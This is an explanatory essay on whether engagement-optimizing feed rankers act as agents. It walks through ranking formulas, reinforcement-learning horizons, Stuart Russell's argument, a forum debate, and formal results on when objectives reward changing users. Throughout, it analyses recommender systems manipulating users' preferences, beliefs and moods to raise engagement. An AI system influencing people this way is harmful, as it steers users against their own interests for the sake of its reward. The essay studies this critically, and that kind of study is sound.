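# Are engagement-optimizing recommender systems tools or agents?

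## How a feed is ranked, and what "tool" and "agent" mean

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and social media platforms made them central to their products in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The most familiar output of these systems is the feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos that differs from user to user. The feed ranker is the software that scores candidate items for a user and orders the feed by score. On almost every large platform, the score mainly reflects expected engagement, meaning measured user reactions such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits.

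Researchers disagree about whether a feed ranker is a tool or an agent. The ordinary view is that it is a tool for finding what people like. Some researchers hold that a ranker built to raise engagement can behave like an agent that changes what users want, because some tastes are easier to serve than others. Others agree that feeds change people but say that the training process or the company that owns the ranker does the optimizing. Much of the disagreement depends on what quantity the software maximizes and over how long a period.

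### From candidates to a sorted feed

X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026 and a larger version in May. According to the accompanying documentation (X, 2026), when a user opens the feed, the system loads their recent reactions and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from those accounts and from the rest of the platform. For the wider search, one neural network converts the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. Platforms make this rough first pass because scoring every post at every visit would take far too long. According to Narayanan, a few hundred posts usually remain.

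Prediction comes next. For each surviving post, X runs a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, to estimate fifteen probabilities. Eleven concern reactions that X counts in a post's favor, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a long look or a decision to follow the author. The other four are the chances that the user will mark the post as uninteresting, mute the author, block the author or report the post. A weighted sum turns the fifteen numbers into one:

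score(post) = w₁ · P(reaction 1) + w₂ · P(reaction 2) + … + w₁₅ · P(reaction 15)

Mutes, blocks and reports carry negative weights. The system then makes further adjustments, such as keeping a single author from filling the feed, before sorting the posts by score and showing the highest-ranked ones.

Facebook's ranker has worked in much the same way. According to documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked, a trained model supplied the probabilities and people set the weights. In Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The company realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

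Three invented posts show what a change of that size does. The weight on a like is 1 throughout.

| Post | P(like) | P(reshare) | Score with reshare weight 30 | Score with reshare weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.260 (third) | 0.203 (first) |
| Local news report | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.280 (second) | 0.109 (second) |
| Angry political post | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.340 (first) | 0.055 (third) |

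The political post scores 0.04 + 30 × 0.010 = 0.34 at the higher weight and leads the feed. At the lower weight it scores 0.04 + 1.5 × 0.010 = 0.055 and comes last. The order reverses even though the predictions stay the same. The photo and the political post tie when 0.20 + 0.002w = 0.04 + 0.010w, which gives w = 20, so a small change in the weight near 20 can swap them, while a large change elsewhere may leave their order the same.

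The platform records what the user does with the items shown, and these records become training data for the next version of the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google and YouTube, describes the cycle as logging, training and serving. The system trains models periodically and pushes each new one to the servers, where it ranks items until a newer one replaces it. This automated cycle is the training loop. The model does not change between updates, but the feed still responds to the user because recent reactions are among the model's inputs, and the same model gives a different ranking when its inputs differ.

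Logged data is biased because it covers only the items that earlier versions of the system showed. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* with ten hypothetical items, where item number i earns a reward of i and the old system shows the worst items most often, in proportion to 11 − i. A learner that ignores the bias learns to recommend items in proportion to i(11 − i). Items five and six then get about 14 percent of recommendations each, while the best item gets less than 5 percent. The correction weights each record by the new system's probability of showing the item divided by the old system's. On YouTube, it nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the most-nominated group.

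### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to show, given what it has observed. Predicting, weighting and sorting together make up a policy, and engineers can also create one in other ways.

In supervised prediction, training adjusts the model until its probabilities match the logged reactions. Training penalizes only wrong forecasts, and the weighted sum and the sort then determine which items are shown. Rankers of this kind have usually been myopic, meaning that only the reaction to the current item counts.

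Bandit learning, named after the slot machine, trains on the consequences of choices. The learner picks an item, receives a reward (a number that scores the outcome) and revises its estimates. It never observes the reward a different item would have produced, so it must sometimes pick items of uncertain appeal, giving up a little immediate reward for information. A contextual bandit also takes facts about the user as input. News sites and display advertising have used the method.

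Reinforcement learning drops the assumption that each choice stands alone. Showing an item may change the user's state, and the state affects later rewards, so training aims at the whole sum:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over possible courses of events. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The planning horizon is the number of future steps of reward that the training objective counts. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), which describes Facebook's reinforcement-learning software, treats the contextual bandit as the special case with a horizon of one.

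The posts in the table can illustrate the difference. If their scores at the higher reshare weight are the immediate rewards, the political post has 0.34 and the news report 0.28, so a myopic policy puts the political post first. A policy with γ = 0.5 adds half the reward from the user's next visit. If that reward is 0.10 after the political post and 0.30 after the news report, the totals are 0.39 and 0.43, and the news report moves ahead. With other numbers, a longer horizon could instead favor the political post.

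"Planning" can suggest more than happens when the feed loads. Ie and colleagues built their long-horizon ranker from YouTube's existing one, with the same network structure and the same inputs, and changed the number that training teaches the network to predict. For a video that a user clicked, the new target was

target = engagement now + discount × Σⱼ P(click on j at next visit) × Q(j)

where j runs over the videos that the next visit offered and Q(j) is the model's own current estimate of the long-term engagement that follows a click on j. The discount shrinks as the gap between visits grows. When a user arrives, the ranker does not search through possible futures. It computes a score for each candidate and sorts, as the myopic ranker does, and whatever foresight it has lies in what training put into the estimates.

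Companies compare policies with A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new policy, a control group keeps the old one, and analysts compare the averages. Most tests are short, because waiting half a year for every change would stall development. Narayanan reports that Facebook ran an unusually long test on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. If Facebook had relied on the short-term result, it would have chosen the wrong policy by its own measure.

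### Deployed systems that count later engagement

Large platforms began using long-horizon training in the late 2010s, but only in parts of their systems. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning for one of YouTube's many candidate generators, with the reward summed over four to ten hours. A separate ranker still ordered the final list. One of their improvements, which accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 percent in a live test. However, test and control used the same reward function, so that gain does not measure the effect of the longer horizon.

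The experiment by Ie and colleagues isolates the effect of the horizon. For three weeks, a small share of YouTube users got the ranker with the new training target, which counted engagement over a capped number of days, while the control group kept the production ranker, which counted immediate engagement. Sessions with the long-horizon ranker had more engagement time. This is good evidence that the horizon affects engagement on a real platform, but it does not establish that YouTube later adopted the ranker for everyone.

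Facebook did replace a supervised system for push notifications, which had filtered them by a weighted score of predicted reactions. The new policy, which Gauci and colleagues describe, estimates the long-term value of sending each candidate notification and of dropping it, and sends it when the difference is large enough. The policy receives a reward for activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification it sends. In the A/B test, it initially performed as well as the old system, then did better over the following days as it retrained daily on data from its own decisions. Facebook adopted it for certain types of notification. Sending notifications is a different task from ranking a feed, but the case shows that a company put a long-horizon policy into regular use because it produced better results.

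*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes myopic recommenders as the tradition and optimization for long-term engagement as a growing trend. Disclosures from 2025 and 2026 fit that description, though a ranker can also account for later engagement through ordinary prediction, if the label it predicts is recorded after a delay. Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes labels that record whether users return to saved items the same day or within a week. In an A/B test from April 29 to June 26, 2025, with around 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent.

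A later Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), presents a method for finding and combining several such delayed signals, on the grounds that no single one captures long-term value. It also cites work at Netflix that uses a proxy reward to train a bandit learner for long-term satisfaction. The choice of algorithm therefore does not determine how far into the future a system's objective extends. Work on full reinforcement learning also continues. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a candidate generator on the reward of a whole session, using only logged data.

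X's published formula looks myopic by comparison. Every term is a reaction to the current post, and none represents the user's later visits. But the first release, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates to January 20, 2026, omitted the weights, the model's internal parameters and the training data, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Outsiders could confirm that X computes a weighted sum, but could not tell how much a reply counted relative to a like. The May version added a small pre-trained model that anyone can run. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann judged the new code less transparent than it first appears, because a transformer now controls the selection, whereas earlier versions openly revealed some of the platform's preferences. Even if the formula is myopic, the people who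 choose its weights may take a longer view.

### "Tool" and "agent"

In AI safety writing, the contrast goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI might be safer as a tool than as an agent. A tool in his sense finds the option that scores best by some criterion and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, and a person decides whether to take it. An agent carries the option out. Later writers have tended to focus less on who acts and more on goals. They use "agent" for a system that selects actions for the sake of their effects, and they worry that it may select influence over people as one of its means. Karnofsky's distinction is also less clear when other software carries out a tool's answer automatically.

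Neighboring fields use "agent" differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent is any learner that picks actions for reward, and Chen and colleagues call YouTube's recommenders "agents" in this minimal sense. Recommender engineers have recently reserved "agentic" for much more elaborate systems, usually built around a large language model. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) defines an agentic recommender as a pipeline whose components observe, plan, call tools and verify instead of scoring in a single shot. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) places the conventional ranker at the bottom of a seven-level scale of autonomy. An ordinary feed ranker is clearly not an agent by that standard, but the standard concerns architecture and doesn't settle whether a single-shot scorer can end up steering its users.

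Tests of agency in the safety sense can be based on design intent, behavior, or mechanism. Under design-intent criteria, whether a system counts as an agent depends on what its builders meant it to do. Under behavioral criteria, it depends on what the system does, such as whether it keeps bringing about the same result when circumstances change. Under mechanistic criteria, it depends on how the system works inside, such as whether it represents a goal and compares actions by their predicted effect on that goal.

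## The argument that feed rankers change users to raise engagement

The best-known argument for treating feed rankers as agents comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers an algorithm built to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents. Russell thinks changing the user's preferences achieves this better than presenting items the user already likes, because a more predictable user is easier to supply with items that get clicks. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He writes that, like "any rational entity", the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximize its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

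Russell meant this to describe software already in use. He has since restated the argument several times, with varying confidence. In a 2020 conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker for the Future of Life Institute, he said that these very simple algorithms do not know that human beings exist but "still learn to manipulate our brains". He repeated the argument in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, which the trade magazine Computing quotes in *Social media*.

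Russell gave a more detailed and more cautious account in an interview with the World Economic Forum at about the same time. He explained that the algorithm represents a person as a click history, perhaps the last thousand items and which ones the person clicked. The policy picks the next item from that history, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the long-term rate of clicking. Each item changes the person only slightly, but hundreds a day can add up to a large change. Russell said that the algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He called the evidence from available data suggestive but not conclusive, because social media companies keep most of the records to themselves. He also thought that the companies had not intended the polarization.

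The *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July, says that theoretical analysis and simulations "suggest" that recommenders learn to manipulate users, and that company secrecy prevents large-scale experiments to test this. The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI in December, drops the qualification. It lists among the risks of existing systems that recommenders gradually modify people's preferences and personalities "in order to turn them into more predictable consumers of content", but cites no new experiment on this point.

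### The argument step by step

Russell usually gives the argument in a few sentences. With the intermediate steps filled in, it runs:

1. Companies train feed rankers to maximize engagement.
2. What people see in their feeds changes what they want to see.
3. People with some wants engage more than people with others.
4. The learning process can detect which items move users toward those wants, and can adjust the policy to use this.
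5. So the ranker changes users because the change raises engagement.
6. A system that does this is an agent.

Engagement in step 1 need not mean clicks. Russell told Pinker about an exchange in which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said the company had stopped using click-through years earlier because it was the incorrect objective. Russell took this as proof that a company could deploy an incorrect objective on a global scale. LeCun's correction does little to weaken the argument, which works for any reward that depends on users' reactions, including a weighted sum of likes and reshares. The planning horizon matters more, because Russell describes a policy trained for long-term clicking. That description fits YouTube's three-week trial and Facebook's notification system better than it fits X's formula, which looks myopic.

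Few people would deny step 2 if "want" is taken loosely. Ashton and Franklin write in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) that researchers use "preference" for beliefs, moods and psychological traits as well as for likes and dislikes. It is harder to establish a preference shift in the narrow sense, where what someone wants to see has changed, as distinct from what they know is available. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a system keeps relearning from its users, it is hard to know whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. If someone clicks on more and more chess videos, for example, the click record alone is consistent with all three explanations.

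Step 3 is plausible without reference to politics. A person who follows a daily serial generates more engagement than a person who wants one good documentary a month. Russell's prediction of polarization needs the further claim that extreme users are more predictable. His July testimony appeals to "common sense" for this claim and offers no measurement. Someone who only wants the cricket scores is predictable too. Polarization is one possible result of the process, and the rest of the argument could hold without it.

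The technical difficulty is in step 4. The system would not need any concept of a mind. If people who watch a certain kind of video click more over the following month, training on a long-horizon target would raise the estimated value of such videos, and the ranker would show more of them. The ranker does no long-term planning when the feed loads, so Russell's comparison to planning a trip to San Francisco fits less well than another of his examples, the blink reflex. In a 2020 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he observed that an eyelid shuts when a finger comes toward it without the brain calculating the expected benefit, though that calculation would lead to the same action. Behavior can therefore look as if it maximizes something without any calculation at the time.

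Even if the learning process can find such patterns, it may not have done so in a given feed, and step 5 requires that it has. Researchers have looked for the effect in simulations, where they can control how users change.

Step 6 depends on what "agent" means. Russell told the World Economic Forum that a thermostat is an agent, since it acts on what it perceives. By that definition every feed ranker is an agent, even one that has never changed anybody, and the first five steps are unnecessary. They are needed if "agent" means a system that selects actions for the sake of their effects. Some researchers would also object to Russell's claim that the algorithm maximizes "its own reward". Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thinks it is a mistake to say that reward functions specify a system's goals. In his view, reward signals shape a model's internal circuits during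 training, and a model trained this way need not aim at reward.

### Clicks and predictability

In most of his statements, Russell moves from "more clicks" to "more predictable" as if one brought the other. The two can come apart. Information theory measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The formula measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an event whose outcome is certain has 0. The table applies the formula to three invented users, assuming the ranker knows how often each one clicks but not which items they prefer.

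| Share of items clicked | Uncertainty per item | Clicks per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 2 |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 50 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 90 |

The user who clicks on 2 percent of items is the most predictable, because a forecast of "no click" is right 98 percent of the time, but is also the least valuable to the platform. A policy that maximized clicks would move users toward 90 percent if it could, whereas one that minimized uncertainty would move them toward 2 percent, or ideally zero.

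Russell probably has something narrower in mind. A ranker chooses between items, so it gains from knowing which ones a user will click. Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten candidate videos. Ana has a 30 percent chance of clicking on any of them, while Ben will click on three particular videos and ignore the other seven. Both would click on three of the ten on average, but a ranker that knows their habits and shows each of them one video can expect 0.3 clicks from Ana and one from Ben. Ben's predictability raises engagement only because he has favorites. Carl, who never clicks on anything, is just as predictable but earns the platform nothing.

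The argument in *Human Compatible* therefore depends on the feed making users more predictable and on more predictable users clicking more. The Senate statements also rely on predictability. For much of the World Economic Forum interview, Russell argues without it, saying that the way to maximize click-through is to send people a chain of content that makes them "more susceptible to clicking" on later content. This version is stronger because it requires only that the feed make users click more, so it would hold even if the heaviest users turned out to be erratic. Russell does return to predictability later in the interview.

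Ashton and Franklin frame the argument in terms of prediction, writing that a recommender can better predict what users will do by making them more predictable. Predictability is essential only if accurate prediction is itself the objective. Companies do train the networks inside a feed ranker to predict accurately, but they compare whole policies by engagement. A policy that made users predictable by boring them until they stopped engaging would fail an A/B test.

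### Three claims that often run together

Statements about manipulative feeds tend to combine three claims:

- The feed changes users.
- The change raises engagement.
- The change happens because it raises engagement.

CITRIS, a University of California research institute, conflates these claims in a summary of the 2022 study by Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues. It reports that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" users' preferences, beliefs and moods. The word "try" implies the last claim, and a reader could easily take the sentence as a finding about commercial feeds, although the study used simulated users.

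A feed can change people without raising engagement. In Facebook's year-long notification test, for example, the extra notifications ended up lowering engagement. A feed can also change people in a way that raises engagement, even though the ranker didn't choose items for that effect. If political posts get the most clicks today, a myopic ranker will show them. Some readers may then become more political and click on even more of them. The platform benefits from the change, but the ranker would have shown the same posts to people whose tastes never changed.

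Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can test whether a feed changes users by assigning people to different feeds. They must then follow the changed users to find out whether those users engage more. To establish that the change happens because it raises engagement, they must also know what policy training would have produced if the change had not raised engagement. They cannot learn this by observing users alone.

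### The 2021 forum exchange

In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff asked in a blog post and on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021). Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users as Russell describes, but doubted that current ones do. Making people more predictable seemed hard, so any gain from it would be swamped by noise and by the larger, easier gain from showing people what they already like. Freitas-Groff also warned that new information could be mistaken for new preferences. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos because they now know it exists, even though their tastes haven't changed.

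Noise is probably the weakest of these objections for a large platform. Suppose users click on 10 percent of items, and a month of watching some kind of video raises this to 10.1 percent. If clicks were independent, two randomly chosen groups would each need to see about 720,000 items for the difference to reach twice its standard error (8 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.001²). Russell puts the number of recorded events at trillions a week. It is harder to attribute the change to the videos, because the logs do not come from randomly chosen groups. People saw the videos largely because an earlier ranker predicted they would click, and they saw many other items in the same month.

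The objection about existing tastes depends on the planning horizon. Suppose showing an item lowers click probability by 10 percentage points today and raises it by 0.1 points for each later item. Without discounting, the gains offset the loss only after 100 later items. A myopic objective doesn't count those items, so it always favors existing tastes. Under a long horizon, the small gains can add up if the change lasts, and even a slight later effect can decide between two items that are equally appealing today.

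Freitas-Groff developed the point in a reply to another forum member, Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested that feeds could change people as partisan news channels seem to. Freitas-Groff answered that news channels probably work through prolonged exposure, so a ranker would have to recommend many videos to get the same result, and the clicks on those videos would surely count for far more than any later change in behavior. Gooen responded that people do spend a lot of time on YouTube, where recommendations keep returning to the same clusters of videos. Such exposure makes change more likely but doesn't explain why the ranker favored those clusters.

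Gooen also thought the line between information and preference was thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. The distinction makes no difference to a ranker trained on clicks, since a click counts the same whatever caused it. But it matters a lot for Russell's conclusion, because a service that tells people about channels they turn out to enjoy does what a tool for finding things should do.

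Another participant, reallyeli, asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one, that people click on extreme political content and a click-maximizing algorithm therefore shows it to them. Reallyeli described the open question as whether the algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally". SamClarke objected that intention didn't matter, because companies deploy the model that performs best in training, and changing users might be a good way to perform well. Reallyeli then dropped the word "intentionally" and asked what best explains why training selected that model. Reallyeli guessed that training would have selected the same model even if extreme content did not make people's views more predictable, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

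One way to test the claim that a ranker changes users because doing so raises engagement is to ask whether it would show the same content if that content changed nobody. If a gardening video has a 0.32 chance of a click and no later effect, it might compete with a political video that changes the viewer in a way that adds 0.10 expected clicks later. If the political video's own chance of a click is 0.40, a long-horizon ranker would show it even if it changed nobody. If its chance is 0.30, the ranker shows it only because the later clicks raise its total to 0.40, above the gardening video's 0.32. A real feed would contain many choices of both sorts, so the answer is probably a matter of degree, namely how much extreme content the ranker would drop if content did not change users.

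The question can also miss a policy that relies on changing users. In the case where the political video wins either way, the later clicks raised its score from 0.40 to 0.50 but changed no decision. Such a policy could pass reallyeli's test as long as the same items were also the most popular today.

Freitas-Groff proposed an experiment in which one group uses a recommender and another does not. Both groups then enter the same environment, and researchers check whether the first has become more predictable. This would test whether the recommender changes people, though Freitas-Groff acknowledged that it would not separate changes in information from changes in preference. Reallyeli suggested offering the algorithm a choice between an item that many people will click and one that fewer will click but that polarizes those who do. If the algorithm regularly chose the polarizing item, immediate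 clicks could not easily explain the choice. Researchers would still have to rule out that it chose the item for some other immediate reaction, such as reshares, and reallyeli was not sure that such pairs occur naturally.

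## When an engagement objective rewards changing the user

The experiments that forum members proposed in 2021 would test what a ranker does, not whether its objective rewards changing people. Mathematics can partly answer that second question without data. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote, Russell and two colleagues worked out conditions under which the policy that scores best on an engagement objective changes the user. An objective can reward such a policy even if no learning algorithm finds it. Research on whether algorithms do find such policies uses terms such as "user tampering" and "hidden incentives".

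### A model in which the user can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a single fixed reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' "dynamic reward" version, the reward function varies with θ, the user's cognitive state, which includes any tastes, beliefs or moods that affect how the user evaluates what the system does. The same item can therefore earn a different reward from the same person a month later. The system's actions can also change θ.

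Influence needs a point of comparison. The model supplies one with an inaction policy, π₀, which always does nothing. The course that θ takes under π₀ is the user's natural evolution. A policy π influences the user if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

A policy influences a user if the user's likely path under it differs from the path they would have taken had the system done nothing. Someone who would have become a football fan anyway does not count as influenced. An objective has an influence incentive if and only if every policy that is best by that objective influences the user.

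The definition applies whatever the reason the best policies influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for choosing at random. If random choices happen to change the user, the objective has an influence incentive, even though the change adds nothing to the score. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which applies only if the system could get a different score by setting the user's path directly. The difference matters for Russell's argument. A myopic ranker that makes its readers more political only as a side effect can have an influence incentive under the broad definition, but that does not support the claim that it changes people because the change raises engagement.

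### Adding up engagement as it occurs

In the sum that reinforcement learning maximizes, companies generally set each step's reward equal to the engagement at that step. The person who clicks at step 50 is the user as they are at step 50, after 49 earlier items have had their effect. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective real-time reward:

U(π) = E[R(step 0, judged by θ₀) + R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + …]

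Adding up the clicks in the log counts a changed user's clicks as much as the original user's, even if nobody decided that it should. This formula matches a real ranker only under some idealizations, chiefly that a user's history reveals their cognitive state and that people in the same state change in the same way. Where these fail, the true objective is a messier mixture of many people's reactions. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that such a mixture would still contain influence incentives.

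The paper's main example is a user called Bob. At each step, the system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob values exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. The paper describes a second example as mathematically identical. That example gives doing nothing a value of 10 for a user in the natural state, and the table below assumes the same for Bob.

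| Horizon | Expose Bob at every step | Do nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Over H steps, exposure earns 100(H − 2) and inaction earns 10H, so exposure earns more once H exceeds about 2.2. If inaction earned 0 per step instead of 10, the two policies would tie at H = 2, and exposure would still earn more from H = 3 onward. With infinitely many steps and a discount factor γ, exposure earns more when γ exceeds 0.55. In a real feed, a penalty like the initial −100 might come from skipped items or from a report that carries a negative weight.

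Bob's natural self would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he had become a conspiracy theorist. Real-time reward counts that objection only at the first step, because later steps are scored by Bob's changed preferences.

In a second example, the user doesn't approve of the influence even afterward. Suppose the user initially values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being changed values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of the user prefer inaction. But two steps of inaction earn 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the user and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. Over longer horizons, the best policy keeps influencing the user until the last step. Similarly, certain videos might turn a person into a compulsive scroller who clicks on everything more often but still likes those videos less than the alternatives. This fits the version of Russell's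 argument in which the feed makes people more susceptible to clicking.

### Why a long enough horizon creates the incentive

The arithmetic of Bob's case extends to a whole class of models. Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues covers models with finitely many states and no randomness, in which the user has two possible cognitive states, the system can move them from the original state to the changed one, and they can never move back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the very long run. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε above zero,

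r̄(π, starting just after the change) − max r̄(π′, starting from the original state) > ε

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never change the user. Then there is a horizon beyond which every best policy changes the user.

The theorem holds because changing a user loses a limited amount of engagement, while the gain keeps accumulating. If the change loses C in engagement and then adds at least ε per step, the lead after n further steps is roughly εn − C, which is positive once n exceeds C/ε. A smaller ε means this takes more steps. For example, if changing a user loses 50 clicks and the user then makes 0.1 more clicks per item, the policy has made up the loss after 500 items.

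The theorem assumes what step 3 of Russell's argument has to establish, that people with some wants engage more than people with others. It provides no evidence that such wants exist for any real user. It also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and C/ε could exceed the few days over which YouTube's trial counted engagement. Finally, the theorem assumes that the change is permanent, so it doesn't cover Bob's case, since he reverts as soon as the system stops. Exposure produces more engagement in his case only because the system can continue it and still gain more engagement than it loses.

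Newer models allow changes that are partial or temporary. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) represents a user's opinion as a number between −1 and 1 and each recommendation as a point on the same scale. Its users choose how to act based on the latest recommendation and their current opinion, whereas earlier models treated users as passive. Under one of the strategies that users might follow, opinion provably settles at a weighted average of the user's innate opinion and the recommendation. If the innate opinion is 0.2, the feed keeps recommending content at 0.8, and the recommendation has a weight of 0.3, the opinion settles at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 and stays there however long the feed runs. The user has then moved less than a third of the way to the recommended content, and the extra engagement may not be enough to make the change worthwhile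 for the ranker.

*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) models a change in the user that could be even shorter-lived. An item's appeal depends on what the paper calls its gap. Appeal peaks at an intermediate gap and approaches zero as the gap keeps growing. The gaps of the items a user has consumed, with recent ones weighted more heavily, form a reference level, and a higher reference level moves the peak toward larger gaps. Two people who have consumed the same items in a different order can therefore want different things next. A ranker that optimizes over several items could increase engagement by choosing their order, since one item can make another more appealing. Because older items count for less, this could work within a session without changing any lasting taste.

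### Clickbait and the case for short horizons

Several researchers have recommended keeping rankers myopic, since long horizons can create incentives to change people. Carroll and colleagues challenge this remedy with a model of clickbait. In their model, a reader starts out trusting the feed. Clickbait gets more engagement than news from a trusting reader, but it leaves the reader disillusioned and less engaged afterward.

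How far ahead a system plans can change what it shows. Suppose a trusting reader gives 5 units of engagement for news and 8 for clickbait, but clickbait leaves the reader permanently disillusioned, giving only 1 for anything afterward. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. A system that looks two steps ahead shows news, because clickbait now yields 8 + 1 = 9, while news now and clickbait next yields 5 + 8 = 13. If it looks two steps ahead again at every visit, it keeps choosing news and never shows the clickbait it planned. If it instead plans for a period with a fixed end, it shows clickbait on the final step, no matter how long the period is, because there is no later engagement to lose. An ordinary feed has no final step, so repeated planning describes it better.

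Companies have commercial reasons to optimize engagement over longer horizons. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and a test there succeeded. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* likewise justifies its method partly by arguing that optimizing immediate engagement alone could hurt long-term value. The method rewards downstream signals, including the "rabbit hole" in which a user moves from one Pin to another. Long-running A/B tests found higher engagement and retention. These results fit the clickbait model, but higher retention could also come from habits that users would rather not have.

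The clickbait case does not quite refute the advocates of myopia. Bob's conversion is the source of the system's later reward, whereas the reader's disillusionment brings no reward, and the myopic objective does not count that loss. With real-time reward and a horizon of one, the only reward comes from the user as they were before the change, so their later state cannot affect the score. Any incentive to influence the user at that horizon is therefore a side effect. A truly myopic objective does not reward what Russell fears, making people easier to please tomorrow, but it can still favor items that change them.

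Few rankers may be truly myopic, because ordinary prediction can include later engagement, as it does with Pinterest's delayed labels. In 2016, YouTube's ranker scored items by predicted watch time for the whole session. For such systems, Carroll and colleagues treat the longest period covered by the predicted metric as the effective horizon.

### Three effects of lengthening the horizon

Carroll and colleagues reconcile the conflicting advice by separating three effects of a longer horizon. First, it makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system trained over fewer than N steps can never carry out influence that takes N steps. Second, it gives influence that reduces reward at first more time to make up the loss, as in Bob's case. Third, it takes into account losses that come later, as with clickbait.

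All three can occur in one example, given in the paper's appendix. At the start, the system commits to either inaction or influence. Inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on until the reward becomes negative. The user's cognitive state changes only if the horizon includes the second action, so influence is impossible at a horizon of one.

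| Horizon | Inaction | Influence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Inaction |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Inaction |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Inaction |

Influence is the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15. An engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem and could wrongly assume that the horizons in between were safe.

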